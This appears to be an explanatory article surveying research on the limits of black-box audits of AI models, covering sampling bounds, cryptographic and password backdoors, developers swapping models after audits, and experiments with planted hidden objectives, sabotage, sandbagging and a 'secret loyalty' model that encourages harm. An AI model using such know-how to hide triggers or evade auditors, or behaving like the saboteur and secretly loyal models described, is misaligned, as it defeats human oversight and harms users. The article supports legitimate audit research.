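# Limits of black-box auditing of AI models

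## What a black-box audit is, and the argument that it is not enough

An AI audit is a structured investigation of whether an AI system has certain properties, such as a tendency to discriminate between groups or to help people with dangerous tasks. The auditor is usually someone other than the system's developer. In a black-box audit, the auditor can only send the system inputs and read its outputs.

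Much outside auditing is black-box because developers decide what outsiders may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party review of the leading AI companies, reports that these companies often limit outsiders to queries through a programming interface. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that a developer's own staff may see everything. Goyal, Cen and Ho point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) that laws in New York City, California and the European Union have begun to require audits or similar assessments. It is therefore important to know what queries alone can establish.

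### One question, four kinds of access

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant flatters users according to their politics. This would be a form of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to shift its answers towards views the user has stated or implied. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same example to show what different kinds of access are good for.

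With black-box access, the auditor can only choose inputs and read outputs. That is enough for a decent experiment in which the auditor asks the same question twice and changes only what the user says about themselves. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, did this with six leading models and the 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the asker gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the share fell to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. An introduction from a university researcher with no stated politics changed almost nothing, so the shifts came from the stated politics and not from the presence of an introduction.

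The answer is clearly yes for those six models and that wording. But few users tell a chatbot which party they support. They mention where they live or what annoys them, and testing whether a model responds to such hints takes a separate experiment for each kind. The wording of the audit question matters too. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) treats the user's identity and the user's opinion as separate influences, and an auditor who varies both at once cannot tell which changed the answer. Developers' own tests often vary something else. According to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), OpenAI writes each of about 500 prompts in five versions with different slants, and Anthropic asks for opposing positions on paired prompts. Neither test changes who is asking, so a model could do well on both and still flatter its users.

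Grey-box access adds some internal information, typically the probabilities that the model gives to possible next words. Here it would save the auditor many repeated queries. If the chance of an answer in favour of a tax rise drops from 90% to 60% when the user is conservative, the most likely answer stays the same and a handful of queries may well miss the change, but the probabilities show it at once. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that probabilities let evaluators read directly what they would otherwise have to estimate by sampling.

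With white-box access, an auditor can inspect a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its activations (the values it computes while processing an input) and its gradients (how its output would respond to small changes), and can retrain it. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) shows what this can add. Tam ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, and trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property off the activations, to tell Republican authors from Democratic ones. The probe scored an AUC of 0.945, meaning it would rank a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one about 94.5% of the time. When Tam asked the model for the author's party, it was right 64.4% of the time. The two scores measure different things, and many of the tweets have no political content, so the gap is smaller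 than it looks. Still, Tam concludes that the model encodes more about an author's politics than its answers reveal. Shifting the activations along the direction the probe had learned also changed what the model wrote. It continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage when shifted one way, and with "a nightmare for taxpayers" when shifted the other.

None of this proves that the model flatters anyone in an ordinary chat, and an auditor still has to query it to find out. Casper and colleagues had the reverse inference in mind. If no classifier could tell from a model's internals whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be better evidence against political flattery than any number of neutral answers. The logic is sound, but very few models would probably pass the test, since a capable model that has just read "I am a conservative" almost certainly represents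 that fact somewhere. One probe's failure also doesn't show that the information is missing. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports probes for sycophancy about facts and probes for sycophancy about opinions, which each scored above 0.90 on the kind they were meant to detect. When they were applied to the other kind, the scores fell by 0.06 to 0.07 in one model and by 0.22 to 0.30 in another.

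Outside-the-box access covers information about how the system was made and how people use it, including training data, code, documentation and the developer's internal test results. For the flattery question, the most relevant item is the record of human ratings. Raters tend to prefer agreeable answers, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* traces sycophancy to training on those preferences. Knowing who the raters were and what they had rewarded would give an auditor a much better idea of where to look, but it would not show whether the finished model flatters users.

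Papers define these labels differently. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning (further training on examples the auditor chooses) as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* counts it as outside-the-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers logs, hidden instructions and records of tool use, but not the model's internals. Readers therefore learn little from a label without a list of what the auditor could do.

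The model is the trained network, while the system is the model plus everything deployed around it, such as the developer's standing instructions, filters and tools. Anyone who audits a chat product by querying it is auditing the system. If the product treats conservatives and liberals alike, the cause may be the model itself or an instruction to stay neutral. Another company that builds on the same model may leave that instruction out.

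### Five claims against relying on queries

Casper and twenty co-authors, from universities and AI policy and safety organisations, made five claims about what goes wrong when auditors can only query a model. They support some claims by reasoning from the nature of query-only access and others with experiments. All of the experiments predate 2025, and those on language models used models from the generation of GPT-4 and Llama 2 or earlier.

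The argument begins with the number of possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces allows about 10^47 ten-piece inputs, and assistants accept far longer ones. Auditors must therefore make educated guesses about which inputs matter, and they miss any failure that lies outside those guesses. As evidence that this happens in practice, the paper cites work from 2017 to 2023 on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training), inputs optimised to cause errors, and backdoors, all of which typical test sets fail to catch. The clearest case is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour switched on by a feature of the input called a trigger. If the trigger is an odd string of characters, sensible questions are very unlikely to contain it.

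Black-box access also keeps an auditor from studying the parts of a system separately. When an assistant refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it, and the output alone may not show which. The paper cites no experiment for this point, which hardly needs one, but compares auditors to engineers, who ordinarily take things apart to find a fault. It would be hasty, though, to treat this as a limit of querying itself.

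The obstacle is partly what access developers choose to offer. Charnock and colleagues count both switching off the safety filters and querying a "helpful-only" version of the model, which was never trained to refuse, as black-box access. An auditor who can send the same prompt with the filter on and then off can isolate the filter's effect without looking inside the model or the filter.

The claim that black-box audits can mislead concerns what is often called auditor bias, the systematic effect of an auditor's assumptions and choices. It can occur even when the auditor is honest. All the evidence in a black-box audit comes from inputs the auditor designed, so the design shapes the conclusion. The paper supports the claim with argument and examples. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust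 the system's answers to it without fixing the flaw. The paper also cites 2023 work by Schaeffer and colleagues, which argued that some apparently sudden gains in language models' abilities came from how researchers measured them. White-box auditors also make choices, such as which probe to use and which examples to train it on, so the two kinds of audit differ in the degree of this bias.

Of the argument's claims, the one about explanations relies most on experiments. By 2020, researchers had shown that an adversary can fool popular tools that explain a classifier's decisions from outside into giving innocent explanations for harmful decisions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that the reasons language models give for their answers can misrepresent what led to those answers. An assistant that has just praised a policy to please a conservative user is unlikely to give that as its reason.

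Finally, Casper and colleagues argue that finding a failure through queries does little to help fix it. The main remedy is to train the model on the examples that went wrong, which may treat only the symptom and can introduce new problems. They point to several experiments from 2023 in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. This seems the weakest of the five arguments. The experiments show that safety training was shallow, but they don't show whether an outsider's discovery is useful. The developer, who normally has to repair the model, already has full access and can start an internal investigation from the auditor's examples.

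The paper is more careful than its title. It concludes that more access allows more scrutiny, and that nobody can interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditor had. It acknowledges that methods for reading a model's internals are imperfect, and that nobody could yet explain in detail how a leading model works inside. It also acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models compete with white-box ones, and that prompts written by people are among the most effective attacks. It adds that audits with full access can fail because of lack of money, narrow scope or conflicts of interest.

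### Black-box access as the minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask what kind of access an auditor cannot do without. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the learned weights) and the trained model itself. They mainly argue that the first three do not fully determine what the trained model will be like. The same data or procedure can yield many models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, so an auditor who studies only those three has not tested the system people will use, which querying the trained model does.

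Around 2017, one of the formulas Facebook used to rank its news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. This unintentionally amplified emotional content, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur think an earlier audit of the formula might have pushed the company to justify it or drop it. But an auditor cannot tell from the formula alone what the finished feed will show to anyone.

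They also give practical reasons for black-box audits. Queries expose few trade secrets and let an auditor test situations that have not arisen yet, including before release. A black-box test works for any architecture, so it can still be used after a redesign and can serve as a common standard across companies. AI systems are also easy to query repeatedly. Auditing a firm's human recruiters in the same way would mean gathering them all, giving them a stack of applications, and trusting them to judge as they normally do.

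Cen and Alur overstate that last point. They write that black-box audit results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice. That holds only if the system behaves the same way under test as in use, and they list this match as a concern for future work in their closing section. Goyal and colleagues, including Cen, now cite models that recognise evaluations as a reason to study manipulated audits.

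### Where the two papers disagree

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur say that black-box access is not always sufficient, and they cite Casper and colleagues with approval on the value of deeper access for correcting faults. Black-box access cannot reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues never propose to do without queries, which white-box access includes.

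Cen and Alur disagree with Casper and colleagues about how much access auditors should have by default. Cen and Alur would begin with queries and add access where a particular audit needs it. They think auditors often do not need access to the whole development process, because a procedure that has to work at scale cannot be tailored to every system. Casper and colleagues consider a black-box audit a poor one. They argue that poor audits can do harm by creating unwarranted trust, and may become the norm that regulators adopt. Cen and Alur are also very concerned about leaks, but Casper and colleagues think secure ways of granting access can manage this risk.

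The two groups of researchers disagree because they are looking for different things, and both can be right about their own cases. Cen and Alur's running example is New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns outcomes, measured by selection rates for different groups. If the auditor knows the relevant population of applicants, Cen and Alur see no clear need for anything beyond queries. Casper and colleagues worry about rare and hidden failures that nobody has thought to specify.

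Goyal and colleagues tested this by training simulated auditors with different amounts of access, data and computing power. When auditors estimated the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, deeper access reduced their error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for auditors with enough computing power. This is expected, because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs. In a second experiment, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Auditors who saw only the final prediction did no better than chance, while those with deeper access did considerably better. Both experiments used small classifiers with five input features, so they illustrate a principle more than they measure modern assistants.

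The third task used four language models of 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the auditor had to spot lies. Access to one layer of activations raised the AUC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no activations reached 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 reached with 100 transcripts and a single layer. Access helped much less with kinds of lies that were absent from the auditor's training, where even auditors with full access and all the data fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

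### Showing a failure and showing its absence

Neither side disputes that queries are better at showing that a failure exists than at showing that none does. If the assistant tells a conservative one thing and a liberal the opposite, and keeps doing so when the auditor repeats the pair often enough to rule out chance, then it flatters, whatever it does elsewhere. Showing that it never flatters is harder. Casper and colleagues state that a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system "without additional assumptions".

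Cen and Alur reach a similar conclusion through statistics. If f is the system and g(f) is the amount by which it exceeds what a rule allows, the system complies when g(f) ≤ 0. An audit that presumes compliance takes this as its null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the evidence overturns it. Enough flattering answers will overturn it, but a run of neutral answers cannot confirm it, because a statistical test can only reject a null hypothesis or fail to reject it.

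An auditor can also reverse the test and presume that g(f) > 0. Neutral answers then count as evidence for compliance, which gives the developer a reason to supply them. Both versions need what Cen and Alur call a model, meaning assumptions about how the evidence arises, such as which population the inputs come from. How strong those assumptions must be depends on the rule. If the rule limits the average difference between answers to conservative and to liberal users, a random sample from a known population of users is enough, and the auditor can state how likely the conclusion is to be wrong. If it limits the worst case, the most flattering answer that any user could ever get, the auditor can infer little about inputs outside the sample without a further assumption linking them to those inside it. One such assumption is that the system treats similar inputs similarly, which is false for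 a system with a backdoor.

An auditor who looks inside the model still has to make assumptions, but different ones. For example, if a probe finds no trace of the user's politics, the auditor must assume that the probe would have found one if it were there.

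## What a finite number of queries can prove

Suppose an assistant gives a dangerous answer to one in every 1,000 of the questions an auditor might ask, and the auditor draws questions at random. If e is the share of questions that cause a failure, the probability that m independent queries all find no failure is (1 − e)^m. With e = 0.001, the auditor has a 37% chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 queries. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates that a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 2,996 queries, and a 99% chance requires 4,606.

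In practice the auditor knows the test result and wants to know the failure rate. Suppose 1,000 queries produced no failures. If the true rate were 0.3%, this would happen about 5% of the time, so by the usual 95% standard the auditor can rule out only rates above about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would mean about 30,000 failures over 10 million uses. As a rule of thumb, m queries without a failure rule out only rates above about 3/m, so an auditor needs about 3 million of them to rule out rates above one in a million.

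*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) shows that the strength of the evidence from a clean run, one with no failures, depends on the failure rate being tested. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of a clean run on 299 prompts. Kaur credits this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful prompts, is more than large enough to test for a 1% rate, but it provides little evidence about a rate of 0.1%. Kaur compares a model that fails 0.1% of the time with one that fails half as often. An auditor who initially thought the two equally likely should, after a clean run on all 520 prompts, still put the chance of the worse one at 44%. These models are hard to distinguish because their failure rates are so close, but even if the alternative is a model that never fails, the chance only drops to 37%.

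Kaur also argues that, for common failures, a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. This is true at a rate of 1%, but both results are then evidence for the lower rate. A model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so even one failure is fewer than expected. By Kaur's formulas, the rate in question must be between about 0.13% and 0.27% for the two results to point in opposite directions and the clean run to be the stronger.

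Skilled testing can be far more efficient than random prompts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign (a deliberate effort to make a model misbehave) succeeds against 90% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is flawed drop by a factor of nine. In Kaur's comparison of 0.1% with half that rate, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to random prompts to lower the odds as much. A failed campaign provides no evidence if it would have succeeded against 90% of flawed models and 90% of sound ones. These numbers are illustrative. To use real ones, an auditor would have to learn both success rates by trying the campaign on models whose flaws are already known.

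### Rare in testing, common in use

This arithmetic applies only to the population of inputs the auditor sampled from. Srivastava's main concern is that users' inputs may come from a different one. Call an input a trigger if it causes the bad behaviour, and let e be the share of triggers among test inputs and d their share in real use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow, used by someone who drives only in a snowy region. Here e is tiny and d is close to 1, even though nobody has hidden anything.

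The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives the same answers to every ordinary input but behaves badly on triggers. Each answer gets a harm score from 0 to 1, and L is the gap between the unsafe model's average score on triggers and on everything else. In real use, the average harm from the two models therefore differs by at least dL. The auditor has to estimate that average from m test queries. With a probability of at least (1 − e)^m, none of the queries contains a trigger. Both models would then give the same answers, so the auditor's estimate has to serve for both. If it is right for the safe model, it is wrong by at least dL for the unsafe one, and an estimate halfway between the two averages is wrong by at least dL/2 for each.

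From this, Srivastava derives a lower bound on the auditor's expected error. For at least one of the two models, it is no smaller than (dL/4)(1 − e)^m. (The 4 comes from a general lemma. The argument above supports a 2.)

Suppose a model fails on every trigger and on no other input, so that L = 1. Triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs but 20% of real use, and the auditor makes 1,000 queries. The chance that no query contains a trigger, (1 − e)^m, is then 0.905, and the bound is 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045. This model fails 20% of the time in use, while the other model never fails. For at least one of them, the auditor's estimate will be off by at least 4.5 percentage points on average.

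With 100,000 queries the bound falls to nearly zero, because about ten of them would contain a trigger. Even then, the auditor would learn only that the model fails on a kind of input that makes up one in 10,000 test inputs. To learn that the model will fail in 20% of real uses, the auditor also has to know how often users send such inputs.

The theorem adds little to the sampling arithmetic, but it is useful because it separates e from d. An auditor treats the two as equal whenever they use the failure rate on a test set as an estimate of the failure rate in use. Sampling from real use would avoid this problem, and ten queries would then have an 89% chance of including a trigger. Some developers already try to do this. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) describe OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a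 model misbehaves in conversations like those of real users. They note that it also loses precision when the behaviour is rare enough, as the arithmetic implies.

A competent auditor would follow up odd answers rather than sample blindly. Srivastava has a separate theorem for adaptive auditors, who choose each query based on earlier answers. It shows that adapting doesn't help in the worst case, where a model's triggers are scattered as if at random among the possible inputs and each input has a chance e of being one. (Srivastava builds this case from hash functions, under which any m inputs behave like independent draws.) An ordinary answer to one input then reveals nothing about similar inputs. The next query still has a chance e of hitting a trigger, however the auditor chooses it, and the chance that m queries hit at least one is at most m × e.

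This result is much weaker than it first appears. The bound on the error is now (eL/4)(1 − me), with e in place of d. Triggers scattered at random make up, on average, the same share of real use as of any other set of inputs, so they cannot be rare in testing and common in use. With the numbers from the earlier example, the guaranteed error falls from 4.5 percentage points to about 0.002. Srivastava explains this limitation in a remark. Real failures also tend to cluster. A car that handles snow badly probably handles sleet badly too, and an auditor who notices the problem with snow will test sleet.

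### Triggers that only one party can produce

Triggers can be common in use yet impossible for an adaptive auditor to find only if somebody plants them. Srivastava shows how this could work with a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. Each input has two parts, x and p, and the model misbehaves when f(p) = x. A random pair almost never matches, but whoever holds the secret can take any x, compute a matching p, and so turn every real input into a trigger. In this case e is practically 0 and d is 1.

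Srivastava points out that an auditor could avoid having to reverse f by picking any p, computing f(p) and using the result as x. To close this loophole, the theorem assumes that the auditor cannot compute f at all. This is a strange assumption, since the forward direction of such functions is normally public, and it makes the cryptography almost unnecessary. A long random password, built into the model and otherwise known only to whoever sends the real inputs, would defeat a query-only auditor just as well. Researchers have trained language models that respond to passwords in this way.

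Anyone who sees one triggered input can reuse its password. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already described a backdoor that avoids this weakness and does not need Srivastava's condition. It uses digital signatures, which anyone with the public key can check but only the holder of the private key can produce.

In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model that decides on loans. The firm adds a routine that reads part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature on it. If the signature is valid, the routine overrides the model's decision. The firm can then sell applicants a service that alters a few insignificant digits of their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, and guarantees approval. The bank can test the model on as many past applications as it likes,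 but as long as the signature scheme is secure, no feasible computation will find even one application on which the doctored model and the original disagree. Studying applications that the firm has already altered doesn't help anyone alter a new one.

This remains true even if the bank has a full description of the doctored model. White-box access would still help, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the signature check, and an expert who examined the model might well notice it. The bank would then know that something was wrong, but not which applications would pass the check.

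For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also hide the backdoor from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. The firm follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers it starts from. To tell these from honest random numbers, an auditor would have to solve problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Both kinds of model have a single hidden layer, whose random weights do not change during training. Modern networks adjust all their layers in training, and the researchers leave open whether such a backdoor would survive that. Still, the result means that white-box access does not, in general, guarantee that an auditor will find a backdoor either.

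*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) rules out one way of getting such a trigger into a model. In the kind of poisoning it studies, the attacker's secret rule affects training only through the labels on the training examples. If a certain number of labelled examples is enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with the same number of examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. The model therefore cannot learn a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

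Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's and defender's success rates rose together when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. This result does little to help a black-box auditor, who usually has no labelled examples of triggers to learn from. But it narrows down who could carry out the cryptographic worst case, because the attacker would need another method, such as writing the weights directly or choosing the random numbers. The developer and its suppliers are best placed to do that.

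A defender may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse one method, which adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's outputs. It works if the noise is larger than the change the attacker makes to an input, so an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can defeat the method by making a larger change.

### Does a probe escape the limit?

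Srivastava also has a result in favour of white-box access. Suppose the auditor has a probe that can tell from the model's activations whether an input is a trigger. The probe's quality, g, is the share of triggers it catches plus the share of other inputs it correctly clears, minus 1. A perfect probe has g = 1 and a useless one has g = 0. According to the theorem, (18/(g²t²)) × ln(12/h) samples are enough for the auditor to estimate the average harm in real use to within t, with a probability of at most h that the error is larger. The formula doesn't contain e, so the number of samples doesn't depend on how rare triggers are in testing. Srivastava concludes that looking inside the model overcomes the barrier that black-box auditors face.

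The comparison is uneven because the white-box auditor in this theorem has samples from real use, while the black-box auditors in the earlier theorems have none. A black-box auditor with the same samples could send them to the model, score the answers and take the average. By Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result on averages that Srivastava uses for the white-box theorem, this takes ln(2/h)/(2t²) samples, or about 740 for a tolerance t of 5 percentage points and a 5% chance h of missing it. For a probe that is right 90% of the time both on triggers and on everything else, Srivastava's formula gives about 62,000 samples from real use and as many from testing. Both formulas give a sufficient number of samples, and the white-box number may be far above the minimum. But the data from real use, not the probe, clearly solves the auditor's problem here.

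The theorem also assumes that the auditor knows how accurate the probe is. To measure how often the probe catches triggers, the auditor needs some known triggers, which were hard to find in the first place. A detection rate measured on one kind of trigger may not hold for another, as happened with the sycophancy probes described earlier.

The proof also seems to contain an error. Srivastava uses the test inputs to estimate how badly the model behaves on triggers, and counts every input towards the precision of that estimate. Only inputs that contain a trigger help with this estimate, and if one input in 10,000 contains a trigger, 62,000 inputs will include about six that do. Probes may still save an auditor work, for example when real inputs are plentiful but scoring the answers is slow or expensive, though this theorem doesn't establish how much.

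### When the developer changes the model after the audit

The analysis so far assumes that the model stays the same, but a company that faces a fine for discrimination has a motive to change it. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) consider a lender that answers the auditor's queries honestly and then switches to a different model, perhaps a more profitable one. The only constraint is that the new model must give the same answers to the auditor's earlier queries, since the auditor could repeat them. The auditor measures unfairness as the difference between two groups' approval rates. Yan and Zhang call an audit manipulation-proof if the unfairness of every model the lender could switch to under this constraint is within a set margin of the auditor's estimate.

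Random sampling gives a good estimate, but it isn't manipulation-proof. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, an auditor estimates the gap in a lender's approval rates between a group of 10,000 applicants and a second group that the lender always rejects. About 24 random queries give the auditor a 90% chance of estimating the gap to within 25 percentage points. But the lender then knows which 24 applicants the auditor asked about, and can treat the other 9,976 however it likes. To keep the estimate within the same margin however the lender treats the remaining applicants, the auditor would have to query about 5,000.

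The auditor can do much better if the lender's model has a simple form. Suppose the model computes a weighted sum of an applicant's features and approves everyone above a cutoff. A modest number of well-chosen queries then shows roughly where the cutoff lies, and the lender cannot change many decisions without contradicting an earlier answer. Yan and Zhang describe the best possible non-random method for choosing queries. They also prove, under a standard assumption about hard problems, that no efficient algorithm can closely approximate the number of queries this method needs, and they offer a more practical method that uses somewhat more queries.

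This advantage disappears as models become more flexible. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a company whose type of model can produce any pattern of answers. The answer to one query then doesn't constrain the answers to others, so the auditor gains nothing by choosing queries cleverly (the "No need to aim" theorem). Before the audit, the gap in approval rates can be anything from −1 to 1, a range of 2. After the auditor queries shares s₁ and s₂ of the two groups, the range still open to the company is 2 − (s₁ + s₂). Querying 10% of each group only reduces it to 1.8.

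No real model is quite that flexible, so Godinot and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained four common types of model for tabular data, from linear models to boosted decision trees, with many settings on three datasets, the largest covering about 22,000 people. Each audit queried 10% of the data. More flexible models gave the company more leeway, and on two of the datasets the most flexible ones left it almost the full range of 2. In most cases, choosing the hardest-to-audit settings would have reduced the model's accuracy by less than 1%.

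In the same experiments, though, the settings that predicted best on the two larger datasets were also easy to audit. A company that only wanted an accurate model would probably end up with one that an auditor could assess reliably with random queries, so the problem is companies that set out to evade the audit. It is less clear what this implies for language models. They are flexible, but the experiments didn't include any, and the theorem is about yes-or-no decisions on a fixed list of cases.

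Godinot and colleagues conclude that regulators should have more than black-box access or require certificates, which are easily checked proofs of compliance. More access would not be enough on its own, since a company can show an auditor the weights of one model and then deploy another. The auditor needs a way to confirm later that the audited model is the one in use. New random queries after release would also catch many swaps, provided the company could not tell they came from the auditor. Both papers assume that the auditor cannot come back with new questions, and that assumption is a large part of why the problem looks hopeless.

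A company could also cheat during the audit itself by temporarily using a different model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) gives the example of a social media platform that moderates posts more leniently until the auditor has finished. As a defence, the paper proposes that the auditor compare the platform's answers with a labelled dataset that the auditor keeps private. A model that can detect a test may also behave differently during an audit without any help from the company.

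### What extra assumptions buy

These theorems describe worst cases. Srivastava writes that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers, and Yan and Zhang's lender may switch to any model, however odd, that fits its past answers. An auditor willing to assume that a system is not such an extreme case can learn much more from a similar number of queries.

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses once might succeed on the hundredth or thousandth attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls a query's chance of success its elicitation probability. An auditor who records only that the model refused can't distinguish a query with a 1% chance of success from one with a chance of one in a billion, although the first is much more worrying.

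In their experiments, the highest elicitation probabilities rose in a fairly regular way as the number of queries grew. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries that score above a given level falls roughly in a straight line as the level rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it. To forecast the highest probability among 100,000 queries, they read off the score that only one query in 100,000 should exceed and convert it back into a probability.

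Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, they were within a factor of ten of the true figure in 86% of cases. That margin is wide, but simple counting is much less informative. By the 3/m rule, 900 clean queries are compatible with anything from no failures to about 300 in the next 90,000. When they forecast the single most dangerous query, they underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a standard statistical alternative.

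Most of these experiments needed grey-box access, because they used the probability that the model assigned to a harmful sentence or keyword. A smaller experiment, on Claude 3.5 Haiku, used only the model's sampled answers. Its forecasts were still fairly accurate, but it needed at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same population, so their method does not account for the difference between e and d. They never forecast for more than 1,000 times as many queries as they tested, whereas a popular assistant may receive billions of queries a day.

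Eshra and colleagues' method needs no internal information and suits behaviour that comes in degrees, such as excessively long answers. Suppose the auditor sends a batch of random prompts and keeps the 10% that produced the longest answers. The auditor then makes small random changes to those prompts, keeps only the changes that still produce answers at least that long, and again selects the 10% with the longest answers. After three rounds, the auditor has a fair number of examples of behaviour with a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 queries to estimate the probability of extremely long answers from models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

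The prompts are strings of word-pieces that a fixed random procedure picks from another model's vocabulary, and the paper warns that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use. The results also varied a lot with the choice of that other model. The method is therefore better for comparing models on the same set of prompts than for predicting what will happen to users.

An auditor with white-box access can estimate the risk of a single query with very few samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that shifts a model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples answers from that version, and reweights them to estimate how often the original would give the same answers. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would most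 likely contain no harmful answer.

Jones et al. and Eshra et al. both rely on rare failures being extreme cases of something more common, such as a slightly raised chance of a harmful answer or a reply that is somewhat too long. This is probably true of many failures that arise by accident in training, but it isn't true of failures triggered by a password. A model with a well-hidden password is almost certain to misbehave on any query that contains it and almost never misbehaves otherwise. The ten highest scores in a test would come from queries unrelated to the password, and extending a line through them would not reveal that it exists.

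## Experiments with planted behaviours: what auditors found and missed

The theorems about hidden triggers don't establish how often auditors miss the flaws that models actually have. This is hard to measure with an ordinary model because nobody knows what the audit should have found. Researchers therefore train a model organism, which is a model with a flaw they have chosen, and count how often auditors who don't know the flaw identify it.

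Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an auditing game in which teams of researchers investigated a model that colleagues had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of the four teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), but black-box access was not enough in a later game with models that deliberately underperformed. *AuditBench* adds that games with human auditors are hard to repeat, because people cannot play again once they know the answer. AI agents can play repeatedly, so most newer experiments use them as auditors.

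Audits can work well when the flaw is blatant and nobody has trained the model to hide it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage work for Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. Petri, an auditing agent that holds test conversations with a model and scores them, produced about 2,100 transcripts. One researcher then had two hours to identify the saboteurs and classified all five models correctly.

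Without the researcher, the agent would have exposed only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on single conversations, the agent nearly always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into a summary and average scores. Someone still had to read the right transcripts to find it. The harmless versions also misbehaved more often than released Claude models do, so the saboteurs' averages stood out less.

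### How much the auditor has to know

The researcher in that game knew to look for sabotage, but an outside auditor may have no such lead. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) varied how much the auditor knew. They gave three Qwen models (1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters) a secret loyalty, which is a hidden tendency to serve the interests of one person or group. In this case the loyalty was to a politician whom the paper does not name. The models encouraged serious harm when a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

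About 60,000 invented conversations taught the models both when to act and when to refuse. In new conversations that met the condition, each model showed the loyalty about 70% of the time. It did so in at most 2.5% of conversations where the user either held no extreme views or wanted to act against the politician, and in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians. A real user could set off this trigger by accident because, unlike a password, it requires no secret, but few auditors would think to test it.

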